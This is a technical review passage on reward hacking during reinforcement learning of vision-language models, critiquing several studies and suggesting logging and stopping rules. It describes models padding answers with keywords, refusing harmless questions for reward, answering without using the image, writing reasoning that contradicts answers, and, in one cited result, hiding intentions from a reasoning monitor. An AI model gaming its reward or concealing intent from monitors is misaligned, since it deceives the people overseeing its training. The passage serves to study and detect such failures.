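Adding ambiguous questions to the training and test sets raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under R1 and from 25.5% to 30.6% under R2. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the rewards rather than the questions' difficulty. This is plausible for R1, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering. But R2 gives more for answering, and the rate still rose by about five percentage points. Harder questions, or less reliable judging of them, could be part of the reason.

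A simpler example of a misleading reward comes from training on charts, where a reward that checked only the format grew by a factor of 4.7 while accuracy grew by a factor of 1.1.

Hacking may not keep falling as models get larger, and the fall so far may partly reflect what the judge can detect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group, argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Hacking could become both rarer and more sophisticated with size. A larger model has less need to give an empty answer when it can write a good one, but it may also find errors in the reward that a smaller model would miss. All of R1's obvious exploits are crude, so this experiment provides little evidence about subtle ones.

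### Keyword checks and a VLM judge

R3 comes in two versions. The keyword version starts with a list of objects, people and actions that Qwen3.5-397B found in each image, about 19 per image on average. It gives a bonus for mentioning them and a penalty for other words:

$$r_{\text{R3}} = r_{\text{R2}} + 0.75\sqrt{m} - 1.6\,u$$

Here $m$ is the share of the list that the response mentions, and $u$ is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. (For refusals of risky questions, both terms count for less.)

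Suppose the list for a kitchen photograph has 16 words. The response has 20 content words, of which 4 are on the list and 4 describe things that aren't in the photograph. The bonus is 0.375 and the penalty is 0.32. The policy then adds "toaster, sink, window, tap" and eight more words from the list. The bonus doubles to 0.75, and the penalty falls to 0.20 because the 4 false words are now a smaller share of the text. The response loses 0.12 for the extra length, so its reward rises by 0.375 overall, though it still makes the same false claims.

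The rule also penalizes some honest answers. If the list and the reference both have "mug", it treats "cup" as an invented object. It does not penalize a response that puts a real mug in the wrong place, provided that all the words in the response are on one of the lists.

The judge version replaces both terms. During training, Qwen3-VL-235B checks whether the image supports the response's main claims. A supported response gains 1 point, a partly supported one gains 0.25, and an unsupported one loses 1. Refusals get 0.

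On the safety questions, the keyword version raised RHR 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points above R2's level at every model size. On chart questions, the judge version lowered RHR from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on the verifier's reliability, and that an unreliable check does harm.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate the verifier. The keyword check ran on safety questions and the judge on charts, so the task changed along with the verifier. A fair test would run both verifiers on both tasks.

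The chart result has a further problem, because Qwen3-VL-235B both graded evidence during training and served as the oracle. If it misreads a certain kind of chart, the policy can learn to repeat the misreading, and the oracle will mark it correct. Another evaluator, preferably human, would have to confirm the drop. VLM judges can make mistakes even when they see the image, as the false successes in the robot experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues showed.

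The differences are also small, with the keyword version producing between 7 and 11 extra failures on 320 questions. They go in the same direction at all four model sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, all four models used the same test, and the paper reports one figure for each setting, with no range from repeated runs.

RHR isn't an ideal measure for this comparison either. The judge's instructions describe hacking as irrelevant answers, needless refusals, stock phrases and excessive caution. They don't mention invented visual details, which R3 was meant to prevent. The keyword version could have made such details more or less common without a matching change in RHR.

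The practical advice holds despite most of these objections. Yao and colleagues recommend leaving visual evidence out of the reward if keyword matching is the only way to check it. Even if the harm was partly due to chance, the keyword check did not reduce hacking at any size, and its formula rewards padding.

### Three algorithms under a deliberately bad reward

Yao and colleagues also tested whether some training algorithms exploit a bad reward more readily than others. Their test reward gives 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", whatever the question. Other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" get 1 point, and the rest get −1. Responses over 15 words lose additional points.

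The test compared GRPO with two related algorithms, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability.

| Algorithm | RHR | Share of benign questions with a worse response |
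|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% to 53% across sizes | High at every size |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% across sizes | 79.5% at 2B, 86.1% at 8B |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B | 78.2% at 2B, 73.9% at 8B |

Yao and colleagues call GRPO the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, although DAPO had the lowest rate at 8B. They suggest that GRPO's normalisation weakens extreme rewards, and the arithmetic supports this. If one of eight responses uses the magic sentence and the others get −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. If four use it, each has an advantage of 3.43 under RLOO and 1 under GRPO.

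GRPO may seem to resist the hack only because it takes smaller steps. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and all the runs lasted two passes through 500 questions. With this reward, resisting the hack is the same as failing to maximise the reward. A fairer test would compare the algorithms at the same reward, or let GRPO run for longer. It would also need to include training on a sound reward, since an algorithm that learns everything slowly isn't much use.

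The explanation for DAPO's results is less well supported. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think let larger models keep more variety in their responses, but they list only one clipping value for DAPO, 0.2.

RLOO's rates are so similar across sizes that they may be close to a ceiling. Refusing is the correct response to the risky questions, so a policy that refuses everything can't have an RHR much higher than the share of benign questions in the test.

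The KL penalty, which RLOO subtracts from the reward with a coefficient of 0.04, could do little here. Even if the magic sentence initially had a probability of one in a million, making it certain would add a penalty of only $0.04 \times \ln(10^6) \approx 0.55$ points, while the sentence earns 6 points more than an ordinary answer.

These rewards were built to be exploited, so the rates don't predict how often hacking occurs in ordinary training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model family and used a VLM judge without large-scale human labels. Their clearest finding is that, within this setup, rewarding the content of an answer reduced the damage at every size.

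### Three types of failure

Yao and colleagues sort the failures into three types that can occur together. In decision hacking, the model exploits an imbalance in the reward, for example by refusing harmless questions. In evidence hacking, it adds visual details to earn a bonus without using them properly. In reward-form hacking, it settles on a template that scores well for any input.

The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues divides multimodal reward hacking differently, listing guessing from language without using the image, writing spurious reasoning steps, and gaming a particular metric. Evidence hacking overlaps with the spurious steps, and reward-form hacking resembles gaming a metric, as when VLM-R1's early detector earned its reward by drawing extra boxes. Neither decision hacking nor guessing from language has a close match in the other list. A judge of finished responses can easily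 miss guessing from language, because a lucky guess may read exactly like a correct observation.

Wang and colleagues also classify hacks by what the policy exploits, which gives a better idea of where to look for them:

| What the policy exploits | Example | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Padding a response with object names | Length, repeated words, format |
| A missing check on the reasoning | Inventing a mug but giving the right total | Comparing the reasoning with the image |
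| The judge | Praising its own answer | Grades from a different judge or a person |
| The environment | Changing a test or log that determines the reward | Records of the policy's actions |

The last row applies to VLMs that can run code or operate a computer, not to policies that only write an answer.

### What to log

The reward curve is the least informative record unless developers log other things beside it. Most of these are cheap:

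| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Each reward term separately | A minor term, such as length, accounts for the rise |
| An oracle's grades for a sample of the same responses | The reward rises while the grades stay flat or fall |
| The oracle's grades for the highest-scoring responses | Failures are more common there than in the whole sample |
| The starting model's responses to a fixed set of questions | The policy now fails where the starting model succeeded |
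| Length, repeated phrases, boxes, tool calls, and refusals for each type of question | A sudden change, or similar responses to very different images |

High-scoring responses deserve special attention because training reinforces them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses use an exploit, and 30 of those are among the 100 with the highest rewards. The exploit appears in 5% of all responses but 30% of the top 100, so further training is likely to make it more common.

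In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, with a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a planted bias, such as a preference for self-praise. Because they had planted the bias, they knew the score without the bonus. They placed the start of hacking at the first step where two smoothed measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that exploited the bias.

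Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The models learned a shortcut sooner if it tended to occur in good responses early in training. In one run, the estimated start moved from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, so hacking doesn't always have a clear starting point.

A real training run has no score with the bias removed, so an oracle has to supply the comparison. Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking using only the logged prompts, responses, rubrics and scores. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down when the hacking began. Its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't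 measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

If a policy starts to refuse more questions that its image can't answer, it may have learned to notice missing evidence, or it may simply refuse more often in general. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) shows that instructions can change how often a VLM refuses even when the image and the question stay the same. Measuring the policy's refusal rate on answerable questions helps to distinguish the two explanations.

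KL divergence is worth logging but can't replace an oracle. As Wang and colleagues point out, it measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. A large divergence may reflect real learning, and a policy can earn a high reward with very little divergence by adding a short flattering phrase.

Developers should not include the oracle's grades in the reward. The survey cites work by Bowen Baker and others in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. Choosing checkpoints by the oracle's grades can also favor those that exploit its errors, so developers should keep a small set of human-graded responses for the final choice.

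### When to stop a run

A stopping rule has to allow for noise in the measured failure rate. With 300 audited responses and a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. Pausing training at every small rise would waste runs, so one workable rule is to pause when the reward has risen and the failure rate measured by the oracle has exceeded its starting level by more than the margin at two checks in a row.

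*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. This threshold is useful for comparing runs, but it is too late for deciding when to intervene, because training has already been reinforcing the exploit for some time. A confirmed exploit that earns nearly full reward justifies pausing training even if it is rare, since GRPO gives rare high-scoring responses the largest advantages.

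One training run without reward hacking doesn't guarantee that the next will also be free of it. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs of two text models on programming problems and found that the onset of hacking varied considerably between repeats of the same recipe. When they used five runs to predict the median onset in five others with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%. Hacking could start earlier when more responses were sampled per question, because the policy had more chances to find the exploit. It also tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. A developer who changes any of these settings should repeat the audit instead of relying on the step at which an earlier run still showed no hacking.

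Resuming training with the same reward after a pause is likely to bring the hack back. In experiments with language models, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models began to reason about the proxy and how to satisfy it before hacking became visible. Training on the true reward suppressed the hacking, but it returned quickly when training switched back to the proxy. The last checkpoint with good grades may therefore already have learned part of the exploit. It is safer to return to an earlier checkpoint whose high-scoring responses show no sign of the exploit, and to repair the reward before resuming training.

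## Checking whether answers still depend on the image and the stated reasoning

A policy can become more accurate while using the image less. Suppose a policy that carefully counts the mugs in each photograph is right 55% of the time, because some mugs are small or half hidden, and the correct answer is 2 for 65% of the questions. If the policy switches to always answering 2, its accuracy rises by ten percentage points. A correct guess gets the same reward as a correct count. The gain also carries over to new questions from the same source, and the policy can still write a plausible description of two mugs.

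This visual shortcut resembles the text-only shortcuts that reward models learn. Since a judge of finished responses can miss it, developers have to change what the policy sees or reads, or have people compare its reasoning with the image. Each test can also raise a false alarm:

| Test | Sign of a problem | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the image with a blank one | Accuracy barely falls | The question's text contains all the necessary information |
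| Shuffle the frames of a video | The answers stay the same | A single frame is enough to answer |
| Add a false caption, or a false start to the reasoning | The policy repeats the false claim | The policy has learned to trust what users tell it |
| Have people read the reasoning behind right answers | The reasoning has errors or contradicts the answer | The error is a slip that didn't affect the answer |

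### Removing the image

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs with GRPO and DAPO on about 39,000 visual questions. They then tested the policies with a black or white picture in place of each image, or with no image. The GRPO policy's accuracy barely fell. The DAPO policy became more accurate without the images, for example by 3.5% on MathVista. Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned to earn the reward from patterns in the language.

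Finding out whether training caused the problem requires running the same blank-image test before and after training, because a small drop afterwards doesn't prove that it did. Suppose a model scores 50% with images and 35% without them before training, then 65% with images and 60% without them afterwards. The images' contribution has shrunk from 15 points to 5, which suggests a shortcut. If the untrained model had scored 45% without images, the contribution would have been 5 points before training too, and the problem would lie in the questions.

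Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the images did matter before training. Hiding random patches of each image lowered the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by 15.4 points on mathematical tests and 20.9 on medical ones. This isn't directly comparable to the result with blank images, because a diagram with missing lines can mislead a model, while a blank image leaves it with only the text.

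The proposed remedy, DVRP, adds terms to the GRPO objective that compare the policy's predictions for the original image, a copy with hidden patches and a copy with added noise.

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{orig}}\|\pi_{\text{mask}}) - 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{orig}}\|\pi_{\text{noise}}) - 0.05\,\big[H(\pi_{\text{mask}}) + H(\pi_{\text{noise}})\big]$$

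The objective rewards the policy when hiding image patches changes its predictions and penalises it when adding noise changes them. The last term penalises entropy $H$, a measure of how widely the predictions are spread, so that the policy can't score well on the other terms by becoming uncertain about everything.

On ten mathematical and medical benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 65.4% with GRPO and 69.7% with DVRP. Adding only the hidden patches gave 68.1%, and adding only the noise gave 67.0%. Gao and colleagues chose the amount of masking and noise from results on the same benchmarks, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. The masking term has the same weakness as mDPO's corrupted images, because it rewards a change in the predictions whether or not the hidden patches contained anything relevant.

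### Shuffling the frames of a video

Blank-image tests usually examine a finished policy, but *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) followed a shortcut as it formed. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to answer questions about videos, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format. Xu tested it on a separate set of 640 five-choice questions from the video dataset NExT-QA, and describes these as questions about the order of actions and events.

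The policy answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order. The visual-hacking score is the share of answers that stayed the same. A policy that ignores the video and always picks the same option for a given question would score 1, and one that picks at random would score about 0.2.

The score stayed at about 0.75 to 0.78 until step 16, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at about 0.91. A second run with a different random seed rose over the same steps and reached 0.90. Sampling error with 640 questions is about three points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. A developer who saved and tested the model every 100 steps would have missed the rise and seen only the plateau.

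It is less certain that the rise means the policy stopped using the video. Even before the rise, shuffling the frames left three-quarters of the answers unchanged. Some of the others may have changed only because the model was uncertain, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce uncertainty. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* that uncertainty over the answer options fell steadily during GRPO training on images. A less uncertain model would change fewer answers after any disturbance, including a harmless one. Sampling slightly different frames and keeping them in the right order would measure how much of the rise comes from reduced uncertainty.

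### A penalty that can make wrong answers pay

Xu then added a penalty for right answers that didn't change when the frames were shuffled:

$$R = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right, $f$ is 1 if the format is right, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is right and stays the same after shuffling. Xu compared penalty strengths of 0, 1 and 2. The last three columns below were calculated from the published figures by subtraction.

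| Penalty $\lambda$ | Visual-hacking score | Accuracy | Right, unchanged | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Stronger penalties lowered the visual-hacking score by 0.43 and accuracy by 0.27. Xu notes that accuracy fell less and interprets the lost accuracy as the part that the shortcut had inflated.

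The reward formula suggests a less favourable explanation. With a penalty of 1, a right answer that stays the same after shuffling earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. Suppose the policy answers a question four times, twice correctly, and neither right answer changes after shuffling. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The update therefore makes the wrong answers more likely, and the small difference in reward doesn't weaken it because GRPO normalises rewards within the group.

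If a right answer has a probability $q$ of changing after shuffling, its expected reward is $1-\lambda(1-q)$. This exceeds the 0.1 for a wrong answer only when

$$q > 1 - \frac{0.9}{\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, a right answer has a higher expected reward than a wrong one only if it has more than a 10% chance of changing after shuffling. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 55%. Any penalty below 0.9 would give every right answer a higher reward than any wrong one. At 0.5, for example, a right answer that doesn't change after shuffling would still receive 0.5. Xu didn't test a penalty in this range.

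The table fits this explanation. As the penalty increased from 0 to 2, the share of answers that changed after shuffling rose by 43 points. Right answers accounted for only 13 of those points, and wrong answers for the other 30. The visual-hacking score counts changes in both as evidence of watching, so a policy can lower its score by answering erratically.

The penalty also assumes that every question depends on the order of the frames. Without a penalty, the policy answered 78% of the questions correctly even after the frames were shuffled, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Most of the questions therefore didn't require the correct order. Some may be easy to guess from their wording, and others may be answerable from the frames in any order. For example, if the question is what a boy did after falling off his bike, and the only other thing he does in the video is cry, one frame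 of him crying gives the answer. The penalty would count against a policy that used that frame, even though its answer was based on the video.

The loss of shortcuts therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Running the test with blank videos would show how many of those right answers came from language alone. People could also check which questions need the frame order and apply the penalty only to those.

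### Early and late intervention

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters. Three runs resumed from saved versions of the unpenalised policy and trained for 50 more steps with a penalty of 1. The visual-hacking score fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the sharp rise, and to between 0.74 and 0.78 when it began during the rise. When it began after the shortcut had formed, the score stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that the penalty works best if it begins early.

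The run with a penalty of 1 from the start complicates this conclusion. Its score first climbed to about 0.89, almost as high as without a penalty, and only later fell to 0.67. So the early penalty didn't prevent the shortcut, but the policy unlearned it with more training. The late intervention might also have worked if it had run for more than 50 steps. With one run for each starting point, it's hard to separate the effect of timing from ordinary variation between runs.

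Xu presents the work as a case study of one model and one penalty design, and doesn't claim that the same step numbers or strengths apply elsewhere. The sudden rise is a good reason to measure reliance on the image from the first few steps, and the penalty needs changing before anyone reuses it.

### Losing sight of the image during long reasoning

Reliance on the image can also change within a single response. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three trained VLMs at various points in their chains of thought and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On HallusionBench and on MMStar, whose questions require the image, accuracy dropped more than two points from its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

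Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1. It attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. For most of the misreadings, the model had given the right answer at some earlier stopping point. This count is generous, as they acknowledge, because it includes any question the model got right at even one stopping point. On a question with four options, guessing randomly at five stopping points would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time. The two-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

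The researchers call the cause visual forgetting. As the chain of thought gets longer, the model's attention to the visual tokens falls, in their example to almost zero. Some decline is unavoidable. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,000 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, the image's share would be 91%, falling to 67% after another 400 tokens of reasoning. This dilution alone wouldn't reduce the share to almost zero. However, attention doesn't directly measure how much the image affects the answer.

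A better test was to show the models the image again at four points during their reasoning, which raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" at similar points also helped, but less. That sentence adds no visual information, so part of the benefit of showing the image again may come from interrupting the reasoning.

Tian and colleagues then built a reward to counter the forgetting, in a method called VAPO (Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization):

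1. GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each training image, half of them true and half false, without seeing the question.
2. The policy answers the question with a chain of thought.
3. A program cuts the chain at 20 random points, or anchors. At each one, the policy judges a claim by answering yes or no.
4. If the final answer is right, the policy gets a bonus for the claims it judged correctly, and later anchors count for more.

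The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\cdot\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}=1]\,\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the policy judged claim $k$ correctly, $a_k$ is the anchor's position and $T$ is the length of the response. With three anchors at 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through, misjudging only the first claim leaves 84% of the bonus, while misjudging only the last leaves 46%. The bonus depends on a right answer because a policy could otherwise collect it by writing very short chains, which leave little time to forget the image.

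In runs that differed only in the bonus's weight, the average score over six benchmarks was 49.0 without the bonus and 52.5 with a weight of 0.1. This comparison is fairer than the paper's headline comparison with other trained models, which learned from different data.

Earning the bonus shows that the policy can still read the image partway through its reasoning, but not that it uses what it reads to reach its answer. For example, a policy could correctly judge a claim about the toaster and then guess the number of mugs. PEARL's checklist questions have the same limitation. Like other small reward terms, the bonus also determines the update when every answer in a group is right.

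### Cases where perception improved

VAPO's results are also evidence that reinforcement learning can improve perception. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the claims fell to about 0.5 as it reasoned, no better than guessing. After training, its accuracy stayed near 0.9. Some of this gain probably comes from practice with the kind of claims GPT-5 writes, since the measure is the same as the training reward, but the benchmark scores rose too.

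Rewarding only the answer can also help. MGPO's policy learned to choose more useful crops this way. Visual-RFT's box reward improved detection even of objects absent from training.

These results are compatible with the blank-image findings. A policy can't guess the coordinates of a mug from the wording of a question, and it can rarely guess a small detail in a large photograph, so it has to use the image to earn the reward. Mathematics problems often repeat the diagram's contents in the text, and a policy can sometimes work out or guess the answer without the diagram. The choice of training questions may therefore matter as much as the reward. Developers can run the untrained model on every question without the image and remove those it often gets right, as the Qwen Team did with some of its mathematics data.

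### False captions and planted reasoning

If a policy relies too heavily on text, false text should easily mislead it. Zhao and colleagues, at Apple, tested this on five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including ViGoRL. Most questions were multiple-choice and about counting or position. In one test, they gave the model a false caption. For example, a question about the number of chairs in a photograph might come with the caption "This is an image with five chairs." In another test, they began the model's chain of thought with a false sentence and had the model continue from there.

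Both changes substantially lowered accuracy. Adding "But I might be wrong" to the caption, or "But I think" to the planted reasoning, recovered part of the loss. So the models could still get the right answer from the image, but they had given more weight to the false text. True captions raised accuracy, and adding a disclaimer to them lowered it.

The models weren't simply unsure. When Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" as an option, the models chose it for an average of 0.3% to 12.3% of questions, depending on the model and test, and accuracy usually fell.

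The written reasoning was often unnecessary for accuracy. The researchers suppressed it by giving each model a short, empty piece of reasoning to answer from. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 combinations, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one.

Sometimes the reasoning also contradicted the answer. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* gives an example in which a model must count the curtains in a bedroom. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly concludes that there is only one, but it then selects the correct option, two.

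Zhao and colleagues used a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each answer matched the conclusion of its reasoning. Two other judge models gave similar results, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of responses. The models that best resisted planted reasoning were also the least consistent. They often continued the false argument and then gave the right answer. This is better than giving the wrong answer, but it would mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer.

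Four commercial models from OpenAI and Google were harder to mislead and more consistent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the strongest. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness comes from how developers train open models and is not inevitable in these tasks. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the researchers couldn't write the start of a commercial model's reasoning and had to tell the model in the prompt to begin with the false sentence. They also left out cases in which the model gave no answer. The commercial models still made some odd compromises, such as calling a cooler a "bucket" to fit a false caption.

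### Rewarding consistency

To see how training affects consistency, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B using GRPO with a reward for right answers in the right format. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of answers that matched the model's stated reasoning generally fell.

They then added captions and planted reasoning to 40% of the training examples, half of them true and half false. If every caption had been false, the policy could have learned to reject captions without using the image. Training on this mixture brought accuracy with false captions close to the level without them. It helped less with planted reasoning, and consistency still declined.

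Next, the researchers rewarded an answer only when it was correct and matched the reasoning, which kept the answer and reasoning consistent. But when they combined this reward with the added captions and reasoning, the policy learned to follow the true hints instead of checking hints against the image.

GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. Suppose the planted reasoning says that there are two mugs when there are three. Under the ordinary reward, a response can earn credit by continuing that reasoning but still answering 3. Under the stricter reward, only a response that corrects the reasoning earns credit, so if none of the eight sampled responses does, GRPO gets no signal about the answer. When the planted text is true, the policy can succeed just by following it, so most of the successes it learns from are cases of trusting the text. It might help to first use supervised examples to teach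 the model to correct false hints, though the study didn't test this.

The judge's instructions also count a response with no reasoning as consistent. This makes little difference when measuring models that always write out their reasoning, but if the judgment were used as a reward, a policy could avoid contradictions by leaving the reasoning out. The reward would therefore need a separate check that the reasoning is present.

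Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between the training datasets. A small difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one reward produces more reliable reasoning than another.

### People reading the reasoning behind right answers

A text-only judge can find contradictions between the reasoning and the answer, but it can't check either against the image. In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026) had people do this. Their training method identifies the reasoning steps that most change the model's chance of answering correctly, and rewards them as well as the answer. They wanted to know whether this reduced how often the model gave a right answer with faulty reasoning.

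The audit covered 500 cases sampled from each of four benchmarks, and ten experts independently reviewed each case. A case counted as reward hacking if at least six experts agreed that the answer was right but the reasoning contained clear errors, inconsistencies or shortcuts. A GPT-based judge served only as an additional reference. Relying on ten experts makes the audit more trustworthy than a measure such as the Reward Hacking Rate, which depends on a single VLM's judgement.

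The new method reduced the rate relative to two earlier models, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision, by an average of 4.7% on MathVista, 3.3% on ChartQA, 3.0% on MME and 2.5% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. These differences are modest and, if they are percentage points, amount to about 12 to 24 cases per benchmark. With 500 separate cases for each model and a rate of around 10%, sampling error alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. But all four results favour the new method, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

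An audit should report how often correct answers have faulty reasoning, because the rate across all questions can rank models differently. Suppose one model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, 40 of them with faulty reasoning, and another answers 300 correctly, 36 of them with faulty reasoning. The first model has more faulty cases out of 500, but its correct answers are more reliable, since 10% of them have faulty reasoning compared with 12% for the second. The audit should also include the model from before reinforcement learning, and reviewers should see the image but not know which model wrote the response.

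Even correct reasoning may have no effect on the answer. Zhao and colleagues note that their own measure tests whether the reasoning and the answer agree, not whether one produced the other. A developer can test part of this connection by editing the image. If the policy describes a mug behind the toaster and answers 3, the developer can remove that mug from the photograph and ask again. The description and the answer should both change. If only the description changes, the policy can detect the difference but isn't using it to count.
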